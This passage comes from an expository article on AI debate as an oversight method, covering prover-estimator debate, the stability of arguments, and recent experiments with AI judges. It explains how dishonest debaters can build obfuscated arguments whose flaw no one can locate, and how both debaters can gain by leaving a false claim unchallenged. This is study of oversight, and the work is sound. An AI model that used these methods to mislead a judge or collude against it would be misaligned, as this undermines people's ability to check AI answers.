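An overlap of one in ten is enough to make the city's 90% threshold impossible to meet. A more skilful opponent would not make up for a large overlap. With s at 46.5%, even if the opponent challenged every false claim it didn't believe, an unchallenged claim would still have a 4.9% chance of being false.

A second opponent would not necessarily help much either. If two opponents shared no false beliefs with the first debater, and each missed errors independently, silence from both would reduce the judge's estimate that the claim is false from 10% to about 0.1%. If both opponents believed the same 46.5% of the false claims, the second opponent's silence would only reduce that estimate from 5.5% to 5.0%.

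### What an opponent gains by objecting

Irving and colleagues define debate as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An opponent should therefore raise any objection that improves its chance of winning, but it has no reason to expose every false claim.

One reason a false claim may go unchallenged is that the 2019 rules limited the length of objections and let only one go forward. Suppose the opponent finds that the figure for core sample 7 and a claim about the bearings are both false, but the error about the bearings is harder to explain. It will object to the core sample figure. If it wins, the judge learns nothing about the bearings, because one good objection was enough. The judge can infer more about the unchallenged claims when an objection fails. A capable opponent would have attacked the weakest point it could find, so a failed objection suggests that it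 found nothing worse.

Whether a debater challenges a claim also depends on how likely it already is to win. Contesting an objection can put the whole debate at stake, because the last round decides the debate. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has an incentive to make any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. By the same reasoning, a debater who is already 80% likely to win should leave a false claim alone if it could convince the judge of the fault only 70% of the time. A claim left unchallenged by the losing side therefore has much stronger evidence in its favor than one left unchallenged by the winning side.

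Concessions can mislead the judge. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning and faces a petty objection. Conceding it would reduce that chance to 88%. Contesting it would make it the subject of the next round, which the debater would win 85% of the time. The debater does better to concede, even though the objection would probably have failed. A judge following the 2019 rules would wrongly conclude that the objection would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that their instructions did not correctly describe how a judge should interpret silence and concessions. The right interpretation depends on when debaters choose to object, which in turn depends on how the judge will interpret their choice.

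If only the verdict affects their rewards, two debaters can't both gain from leaving a false claim unchallenged. When silence helps one, it hurts the other, who should object. But both may gain from silence if their rewards also depend on something else. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and training deducts 0.1 points from both sides for each extra round to keep debates short. If an objection adds a round and raises the objector's chance of winning from 50% to 54%, the objector gains 0.08 points on average from the better odds but loses 0.1 to the deduction. Both sides would then score higher if the false claim stood. Even without the deduction, two debaters that both wanted a city to approve a bridge, whatever their scores, would have a reason not to challenge false claims in its favor.

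### Whether the judge believes the objection

A judge who can add only two numbers might have to settle a debate about the total of a list of 64. The first debater says the total is 640. The second says it is 630, because the first half of the list adds up to 300 and the second half to 330. The judge can confirm that 300 and 330 make 630, but can't tell whether the total for either half is right. A judge who distrusts both debaters has only unsupported totals, and learns almost nothing from the fact that some of them went undisputed.

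Trusting the first debater is no better. If the first debater can choose the best answer, the second usually has to defend a worse one, and a judge who knows this may dismiss the second debater's objections as desperate. The first debater can then win by explaining as little as possible, since every further claim gives the opponent something to attack.

Two rule changes would reduce the advantage a debater can gain by saying little. The organiser can rephrase the question as a yes-or-no question and assign the sides at random, so that the judge has no reason to favor either, although many questions don't have a clear yes or no answer. The judge can also rule against a debater who neither supports its own answer nor contests the other side's support.

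Reasoning backwards from the end of the debate gives the judge a reason to trust an undisputed total. When no rounds are left, nobody can answer a claim, so the judge should give it no extra credit for going unchallenged. With one round left, an undisputed total for four numbers deserves more credit, because the opponent could have demanded the totals for the two pairs and disputed one, which the judge can check. With two rounds left, the same is true of a total for eight numbers, and with five rounds left, of the total for the whole list of 64. In general, when N + 1 rounds remain, the judge treats an unchallenged claim as one that could have survived a dispute of N rounds. The 2019 rules by Barnes and colleagues similarly count silence only when a debate stops early.

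In some forms of competitive debating, an argument counts as conceded if the other team doesn't answer it. If a judge in an AI debate applied that rule even to claims made in the final turn, the last speaker could win by making a claim that the other side had no chance to answer.

The absence of a challenge is informative only if the debaters know how to dispute the claim, which they may not early in training. Even when debaters are well trained, readers can infer only that neither side expected to gain much by disputing the claim, not that the claim is true. That expectation depends partly on the judge's weaknesses, since a well-trained opponent will not use a turn to dispute a false claim if the judge would side with it anyway.

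An AI judge may have the same weaknesses as the debaters. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

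Neither experiment gave the judge an objection to read, and a good one might have changed its verdict. But if the judge and the first debater make the same mistake, an opponent that detects the mistake has to change what the judge already believes. If the opponent usually fails, training will teach it to stop objecting to errors of that kind.

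## False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters in their experiments with people could often construct obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know the answer is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for such arguments. The proof for the prime-counting debate described earlier avoids the problem only by assuming unlimited computing power.

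### Knowing that there is a flaw without knowing where

RSA-2048 is a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two very large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors except 1 and itself. Bob can run a quick test that shows she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice supports her claim with two others, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. At least one of these must be false. If Bob could always tell which, he could keep halving the range until he had found a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, but she only has to choose X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be false.

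Bob's argument is a proof that his test works. Alice can reply that the proof contains a mistake she can't locate, which is also what Bob has to say about her argument. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat a debate, because Bob could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in his proof would be much easier than factoring the number, so a real mistake would have been found.

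They also gave a general recipe. Let F be the false claim that Alice has to defend. She picks a statement G that is about 50% likely to be true as far as anyone knows, and argues for F in two steps:

- G is true.
- If G is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false. If G is false, the first fails. If G is true, the second fails, because F is false. Alice then defends each step in the same way, with a new uncertain statement. To defend G, she picks H and claims both that H implies G and that, if H implies G, then G is true. After two rounds she has four claims, and exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be that one. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

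In an ordinary argument, Alice would look for a sub-claim that an honest debater might make and that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She would argue for it, then repeat the procedure on the new claims. Eventually she would either be defending something true or have accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost any answer.

### The physics debates

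Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, each laid out as a tree of sub-questions. In one tree, the dishonest answer, "It speeds up", rested on two sub-questions, both answered yes, which rested on further sub-questions. At the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without checking every node. A reader pointed out that the honest debater in the ball example had spread doubt evenly over the sub-claims, as someone might do knowing only that the conclusion was false.

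The honest arguments were long too. Two of them had around 30 nodes each when less than half the tree had been written out. The largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a claim to side with the honest debater. An honest argument about three icebergs had more than 20 nodes before any branch reached a claim simple enough to judge. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of those nodes, because that part of the argument needed rewriting to cover all the forces on the iceberg.

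This evidence is suggestive and doesn't give a measured failure rate. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team hadn't robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had made up some arguments, reviewed them and concluded that someone with practice could get good at producing them. In mechanics, she said, she might notice that an argument was oddly roundabout, since arguments from energy are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

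She was even more cautious in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about a proposed remedy. She thought it plausible that her recipe doesn't work for every claim, and that her honest debaters could have done better by using independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later experiments on oversight had been too underpowered to detect the problem. The fact that they didn't find it is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

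### Why the judge can neither accept nor reject

Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 claims at the bottom of the bridge answer is false, and nobody knows which. An honest Bob can say only that the answer is wrong and that each bottom claim has a 99.9% chance of being true. If all 1,000 claims are true, a dishonest Bob can say the same. A judge who checks one claim will find it true 999 times out of 1,000 when Bob is honest, and every time when he is dishonest.

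If the judge accepts arguments in which nobody has found a flaw, Alice can win with a false answer by hiding the flaw well enough. But if the judge rejects them, Bob can defeat any long and fragile argument, even a sound one, by saying it must contain a mistake somewhere.

Alice could avoid this problem by convincing the judge that Bob would have found any flaw. She may be unable to do so because Bob might have missed one, or because she doesn't know whether he would have found one. Or she may know that he would have, but only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to turn into an argument the judge can check.

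Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments don't follow the reasoning that led the debater to a belief, but honest debaters also have to replace their intuitions and shortcuts with steps a judge can follow. Honest arguments can also be just as long and depend on every step. Mathematicians, too, have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years without finding the flaw.

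Incentives that work against an ordinary lie don't help much against an obfuscated argument. By 2020 the team's rules deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next sub-claim. A debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is can accept the deduction, because winning once the debate reaches the mistake will make up for the lost points. Against an obfuscated argument, an honest Bob has to guess where the mistake is and loses points for each guess, and most of the guesses lead to claims that are true.

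Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose any flaw, either because the argument is small or because reaching a wrong conclusion would take many false steps. In complexity theory terms, debaters who can do only polynomial amounts of work can settle only questions in MA, rather than those in PSPACE or NEXP. MA is roughly the class of questions whose answers can be backed by a proof short enough to write out and check, with some use of random choices. An elaborate debate is then hardly needed, since the debaters could write out their complete arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step.

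### Probabilities in place of a refutation

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. If Alice thinks one of his probabilities is wrong, she has to say whether it is too high or too low, and she chooses the sub-claim on which the debate continues.

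They first released the protocol in 2025. The version of July 2026 works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no at random with that probability, and Alice earns a small initial reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
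3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. This also fixes his probability for each sub-claim separately.
4. The protocol draws one of these combinations at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would be true in that case. Alice gains or loses according to the formula below.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim for the next round. Bob's probability for it carries over.
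6. When the debate reaches the bottom, a human judges the current claim directly.

The rounds count down from d to 0. In round k, Alice receives

s × (v − p) / ρ^k,

where p is Bob's probability for the current claim, and v is 1 if the draw makes that claim true and 0 if it doesn't. If Alice called p too low, s is 1. If she called it too high, s is −1, and if she called it about right, s is 0. In round 0 the human verdict supplies v. The initial reward is 1/ρ^(d+1). Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and she pays him when her total is negative. The number ρ is a setting of the protocol, and since each round is worth ρ times as much as the one before, the human verdict carries the highest stakes.

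The scoring before the last round tests whether Bob is consistent. Suppose he gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, Alice says this is too low, and his probabilities for the sub-claims then imply that the claim has an 80% chance. Alice gains half a point on average, before the division by ρ^k. To avoid that, Bob must keep his estimates for the sub-claims low, and then Alice can pick the one he has underestimated most and take it closer to the human judge.

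Suppose the bridge answer rests on one false claim that nobody can locate. Bob gives the answer a 0% chance of being right. When Alice lists the ten claims beneath it, he says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, and he gives each of the ten claims beneath it a 99% chance. She picks again, and he gives each of the ten at the bottom 99.9%. His probabilities are consistent from level to level, so Alice gains nothing on average along the way. In the last round she can say that 99.9% is too low, but she will then gain 0.001 points in 999 cases out of 1,000 and lose 0.999 points in the remaining case, which averages to zero. Bob has kept her from gaining by the lie without finding the false claim.

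### Stability, and what the proof guarantees

Bob can abuse this power. Suppose the bridge answer is right, all 1,000 bottom claims are true, and Bob gives the same probabilities as before. Alice truthfully calls them too low and earns 0.001 points in the last round. If Bob had been honest, she would have earned the initial reward of 1/ρ^4. If ρ is 4, that reward is about 0.004 points, so Bob does better by lying. If ρ is 10, it is 0.0001 points, so Bob loses ten times as much by lying as he would by being honest.

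Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. Suppose somebody changes the true answers to the sub-claims at random, in such a way that each single answer has at most a probability ε of changing. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way of doing this,

probability that the answer to the main claim changes ≤ ρ × ε.

The changes may be coordinated. In the bridge example, somebody could pick one of the ten sub-claims at random and reverse it. Each sub-claim then has only a 10% chance of changing, but the main claim always changes, so ρ must be at least 10.

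The main theorem in the 2025 preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities (the probability of one sub-claim given the answers to others). Three of the co-authors found the error and corrected the definition. The correction also matters for *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which lists the absence of obfuscated arguments as one of its requirements and relied on the then unpublished protocol to meet it.

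The corrected theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every sub-claim that might come up, and her splits are stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, however powerful Bob is. These conditions may fail on a small share of questions. The other part limits what she can earn by lying. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who holds her average reward down to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

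where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. This holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable and obfuscated. An unstable argument can cost an honest Alice her reward, but it doesn't give a dishonest Alice a way to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness and not for safety.

The limit on Alice's reward is an average over questions, so she may still profit from a lie on a particular one. The guarantee also applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to the strategy that earns her the most, given that Bob will see it and choose his best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that each of the two conditions on her arguments fails on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. With ρ at 4, three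 levels of splitting (d = 3) and ε at 1%, Alice is right more than 95% of the time, but each condition may fail on only about 4 questions in 100,000. They suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice during training, so that she always faces something close to his best reply.

The computation Bob needs is a further obstacle. He only needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the true ones on average, but they have to cover every combination of answers. The bound on his computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in a split. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10^89 for 99. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train one.

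Bob must also have access to whatever Alice knows. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said that if Alice is a stronger model or a very different one, she may steer the debate in ways that Bob can't defend against. Two copies of one model meet this condition best, but they are also the most likely to share honest mistakes.

### Letting the structure of the argument decide the draw

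Li and colleagues' rule, described earlier, applies to the same class of arguments and doesn't require Bob to give probabilities. He either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or draws one sub-claim at random for the next round. The odds of the draw come from a linear program, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under a list of constraints.

Take Alice's sub-claims and the answers she gives to them. A set B of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all the answers in B would reverse the answer to the main claim. Give each sensitive block a weight w(B) of at least 0. Fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the solution to this program:

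maximise the sum of w(B) over all sensitive blocks B,

subject to: for every sub-claim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

If many blocks fit side by side with little overlap, ρ is large and Alice has many places to hide a decisive error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a split is ρ-stable exactly when this value, calculated for the true answers, is at most ρ.

Every linear program has a twin with the same solution. Here the twin puts weights on the sub-claims instead of the blocks:

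minimise the sum of t(i) over all sub-claims i,

subject to: every t(i) is at least 0, and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

Bob solves this second program. If the total exceeds the agreed limit on ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob draws sub-claim i with probability t(i) divided by the sum of the weights.

These odds hold because, if Alice's answer to the main claim is wrong, correcting all the sub-claims she got wrong would reverse it. Those sub-claims therefore form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. So Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing one of them, even though he doesn't know which they are.

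In the earlier example of 99 papers, Alice relies on 66, and at least 17 of them must be false if her main claim is wrong. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 no weight. Every sensitive block then has a weight of at least 1, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9, which is the smallest possible. Li and colleagues use the fractions two-thirds and one-sixth, which gives a ρ of exactly 4. If Alice relies on only 50 papers, each of them is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

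With three levels and a ρ of 4, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 293 runs give a 99% chance of catching it at least once. The table shows how quickly the number of runs needed falls as Alice's majority grows, assuming she claims the same number of supporting papers at every level and Bob uses the exact value of ρ.

| Papers out of 99 that Alice says support the claim | Fewest that must be false if the claim is wrong | ρ | Runs for a 99% chance of catching a lie over three levels |
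|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | about 3,500 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | about 750 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | about 270 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 34 |

With the limit on ρ set to 4, Alice has to claim at least 66 papers to avoid losing immediately, because claiming 65 would make ρ 4.06.

These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They apply to every question, not just to an average over questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that each should be honest whatever the other does. An honest Alice who can answer all her sub-claims and keeps each split within the limit wins every run.

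That certainty depends on a judge who never makes a mistake. Each run ends with one human judgement, and a single loss is supposed to prove that Alice lied. If judges wrongly reject 1% of true claims, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 runs. Several judges could rule on each bottom claim to reduce such mistakes, though this would take more of people's time. Extra judges won't help if people consistently misjudge a certain kind of claim.

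Bob's program may also be hard to solve. It has one constraint for each sensitive block, and ten sub-claims can form up to 1,023 blocks, while 99 can form up to about 6 × 10^29. For a majority vote, a short calculation gives the answer because every supporting paper plays the same role, but complicated arguments may have no such shortcut.

### The limit on any such rule, and the arguments it excludes

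The lower bound that Li and colleagues prove, mentioned earlier, applies even to a checker that sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help it, and may choose each question to human judgement in the light of earlier answers. If ρ is at least some value at every split, over d levels, a checker that wants to be right with probability 1 − ε whatever the human answers are needs at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

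questions. With ρ at 4, three levels and 99% reliability, that is 63 questions, compared with the 293 that the protocol uses. The bound assumes that no two bottom claims ask the same question.

It also assumes that human judgement is a black box, meaning that the checker can ask a question and get an answer but can't examine how the person reached it. In the theory of interactive proofs, protocols become far more powerful when the checker can look inside the computation it is checking. Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods could work for human judgement, because they would more or less require reading the code behind it, but they leave open whether some weaker assumption would help.

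The bound counts Bob's own questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't apply if Bob has learned from training to recognise the false sub-claim and could lead the judge to it in a single run. Barnes has some hope for this possibility. In her comment on the 2025 post, she suggested looking for a protocol that can tell whether the debaters understand a subject well enough to know which branch would contain a flaw. Such a protocol, which nobody has yet designed, could accept long and fragile arguments in subjects that the debaters understand this well.

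Without it, the rules exclude any argument that, like the bridge answer, fails if one of its many steps fails. Barnes gave mathematical proofs as an example, along with any other argument in which errors can accumulate. She didn't think prover-estimator debate solved the physics examples from 2020. A claim that a program is secure can also fail this way if it depends on each of a thousand functions being free of a certain bug.

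Extra evidence at the bottom of such an argument doesn't make it stable. Suppose the bridge needs all ten piers, and Alice supports each pier with three tests, of which two must be right. If one pier is unsound, at least two of the 30 test results must be false, so the chance that a random draw finds a false one can be as low as 1 in 15. With a single test for each pier, it was 1 in 10. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote in 2025 that they had proved that enough independent evidence for the bottom claims always makes an argument stable, but that was before the correction to the definition of stability.

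A better remedy is a main claim that still holds if some of its supporting claims are false. If engineers had designed the bridge to carry the buses on any eight of its ten piers, a false answer would require at least three unsound piers, and ρ would fall from 10 to 3.3. Over three levels with the same margin, ρ^d would fall from 1,000 to 37. Arguments in empirical science and law often have this form, since many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion and no single one is decisive.

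Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on rough human judgement at every step and fails if one judgement is wrong. This is reasonable advice for a contested scientific question, but less helpful for a proof or a bridge, where the conclusion may be true and important even though every step has to hold. For mathematical sub-claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and using debate only for the rest. The claim that all ten piers are sound has no such proof, so somebody would have to inspect all ten.

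## Whether debate brings the decisive evidence before the judge

The proofs about debate assume that an opponent will lead the judge to the claim on which an answer depends. Experiments usually measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict, which is easier to count. An opponent can improve that figure by supplying evidence the judge didn't have, such as a passage from a document, by finding a fault in an answer the judge could already see in full, or by making the judge more cautious about accepting anything.

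An opponent can raise a judge's accuracy just by making the judge more cautious. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and adding an opponent lowers both rates by 15 percentage points. If three-quarters of the answers are wrong, accuracy rises from 54% to 61%, although the judge is no better at telling right from wrong. If half are wrong, accuracy doesn't change, and if only a quarter are wrong, it falls from 81% to 74%.

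Experimenters can detect whether a judge has become more cautious by reporting verdicts on right and wrong answers separately, because a cautious judge accepts fewer of both. They can test whether new evidence explains a gain by giving the judge all the material and seeing whether the gain disappears.

### Quotations from a hidden story

Most early experiments hid evidence from the judges. Michael and colleagues, for example, used stories that the judges had not read, and the judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

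In a research update on its work in autumn 2023, Anthropic described a version with AI models in every role. Each question had two possible answers, and a model that had read the story wrote one argument for each. A program checked every marked quotation against the story and labelled it verified or unverified. Even a harmless slip made a quotation unverified. Anthropic told the judge to trust only verified quotations. The program could confirm that certain words were in the story, but not what followed from them. If a character says he has never been to Mars, for example, a verified quotation shows only that he said so.

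Anthropic trained the debating model to win and the judge to pick the right answer, then tested both on 500 new questions. The judge was right 73.1% of the time before training and 77.7% after it. A blind judge, which saw only the question and the two options, was right 67.2% and 67.0% of the time, respectively, so the arguments added about 6 points before training and about 11 after. Accuracy did not clearly improve when both debaters were stronger, but it depended heavily on which debater was stronger.

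Neither debater saw the other's argument, so neither could challenge a particular claim. Anthropic also did not include consultancy in the comparison. The results show that a judge can learn part of a hidden story from debaters' arguments, but not that an opponent can expose a fault.

Later work suggests that much of the benefit in such experiments came from hiding the evidence from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage. It also reports that Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains over consultancy when they used weak models to judge strong ones in mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images.

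### Assigning one side the wrong answer

In many of these comparisons, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that this rule has the advantage of giving experimenters as many wrong answers to study as right ones. But it also makes consultancy look worse than it would be with a model that chose its own answers and was usually right.

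Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If experimenters assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is 65%. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, accuracy is 77.5%, even though the judge behaves the same way. A debate that led judges to the right answer 75% of the time would beat consultancy with assigned answers by 10 points but lose to consultancy with chosen answers by 2.5. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which lowered the judges' accuracy. When half the assigned answers are wrong, a consultant that always persuades the judge reduces accuracy to 50%.

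Assigning sides also helps debate by guaranteeing that every wrong answer has an opponent. Outside the laboratory, a second model may make the same mistake and raise no objection. A model may also argue less effectively for an answer it was assigned than for one it reached itself, so a judge may find an assigned wrong answer easier to spot than an honest mistake.

Kenton and colleagues compared *open consultancy*, in which the model chooses the answer it argues for, with open debate, in which an opponent takes the other side. According to Recchia and colleagues, debate had no consistent advantage overall. Judges did better with debate when the model's own answer was wrong and worse when it was right, as they would if debate only made them more cautious about accepting that answer.

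### Judges who can see the whole answer

Elasky and colleagues ran debates without hidden evidence or assigned answers. A proposer model solved a problem, and a critic, another instance of the same model, said whether it agreed. The two then argued for two rounds before a weaker judge that could see the problem, the answer and the arguments. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids and applying it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it exactly matched the correct grid. In the open consultancy condition, the proposer argued for its own answer with no critic.

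Debate helped three of the five pairs of models. The first two columns of figures below show the judge's errors as a share of all answers. The last column shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did some checking of its own. Each arrow goes from the figure for consultancy to the figure for debate.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Wrong answers the judge accepted | Right answers the judge rejected | Correct verdicts with the judge's own checking |
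|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% | 67% → 53% |

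In the first three rows, judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, so general caution can't explain the gain. Hidden documents can't explain it either, because there were none.

One programming task shows how a critic can direct the judge to the decisive point. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. A judge that saw only the program worked through the three sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. In the debate, the critic objected to the lower limit. The judge then devised a test that neither debater had tried, with three nodes and a total of 3, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5.

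The gpt-oss judge also failed to use the decisive evidence it was given. For an input of 0, the program printed 4 instead of 1. The critic named that input, although it wrongly gave the program's output as 0. The judge never traced the program on that input. It replied, incorrectly, that the program had a special rule for 0, and accepted the answer with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to verify. Neither condition held for the last two pairs in the table. The rule is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. The figures on checking come from labels by a single AI reviewer, Claude Opus, and no person had verified those labels.

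Even a judge that appears to check may partly be copying the critic's verdict. In the three successful pairs, each judge scored within 3 points of its critic on the study's main measure. The experiment had no condition in which the judge saw the critic's verdict without its reasons, which would help to distinguish copying from checking.

### How often critics let wrong answers pass

Because the critic was free to agree, the experiment also gives measured values for the earlier formula about unchallenged claims. The table below applies the formula to whole answers, using Elasky and colleagues' counts.

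| Proposer and critic | Answers that were wrong | Wrong answers the critic disputed | Right answers the critic disputed | Wrong answers among those it endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 26% | 73% | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 78% | 1% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 3% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 32% | 47% | 4% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35% | 63% | 16% | 19% |

No critic disputed as many as 90% of the wrong answers, the figure assumed in the earlier example. When the Opus critic agreed with an answer, the probability that the answer was wrong fell only from 40% to 26%. These critics also had to say so when they agreed, which should be more informative than silence.

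When the reviewed critics endorsed a wrong answer, they had usually adopted the proposer's description of the problem and checked the answer against it. Judges of the puzzles made the same mistake in 89% to 100% of their wrong acceptances, testing the proposer's rule on examples the proposer had already worked through. In the programming tasks, the gpt-oss and Qwen3-4B judges mostly repeated claims from the transcript and treated that as a check.

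Wrong rejections had a different cause, usually the judge's own faulty reasoning, such as deriving a slightly incorrect rule. In one case, both debaters correctly described how a program worked, but the judge rejected the program for a bug that the code explicitly guarded against. The judge's instructions were to verify the solution independently of both debaters. A judge told to distrust unchallenged claims may invent a fault when it can't find a real one.

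Several controls affect how much credit debate deserves. Elasky and colleagues measured gains with macro-F1. For wrong answers, F1 is

2 × P × R / (P + R),

where P is the share of the judge's rejections that are correct and R is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for right answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. On this measure, the first Qwen pair gained 14 points from debate. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain to 7.3 points, and a judge as large as the debaters cut it to 3.3. With both changes it was 1.9 points, which could be chance. Scores under debate hardly moved across these versions, while those under consultancy rose from 69 to 82 points. Much of the original gain was therefore available from a stronger judge or better instructions.

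The gain came from a single independent objection, not from the extra text in a debate. Adding a second independent consultant made no detectable difference for the first Qwen pair and lowered the score by 5.6 points for the weaker one. Rebuttals mattered little. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening message reached the same verdict as with the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. The experiment did not test recursion into sub-claims.

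In a pilot debate about a mathematical inequality, the proposer's final number was correct, but it depended on an unproved claim about which sequence gives the maximum. The critic accepted that claim and went on to the arithmetic. If only the final number were scored, this debate would count as a success.

### Questions on which the experts disagree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also let two expert models choose their own answers. They kept only questions that exactly one of the two answered correctly, leaving 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from three collections. The judges, which were much weaker models, answered 19.6% of these correctly without help.

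In their debates, both experts had to defend their original answers for five turns. In "disagreement resolution", each expert named the crux, meaning the premise or step that the dispute depended on, and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. Double consultancy gave the judge two separate arguments, written without any exchange between the experts. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
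|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better expert of each pair, with no judge | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. A judge who ignored the arguments and always followed the better expert would have beaten all the other methods on average, although in practice the judge may not know which expert is better. After Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each expert was initially right about half the time, disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

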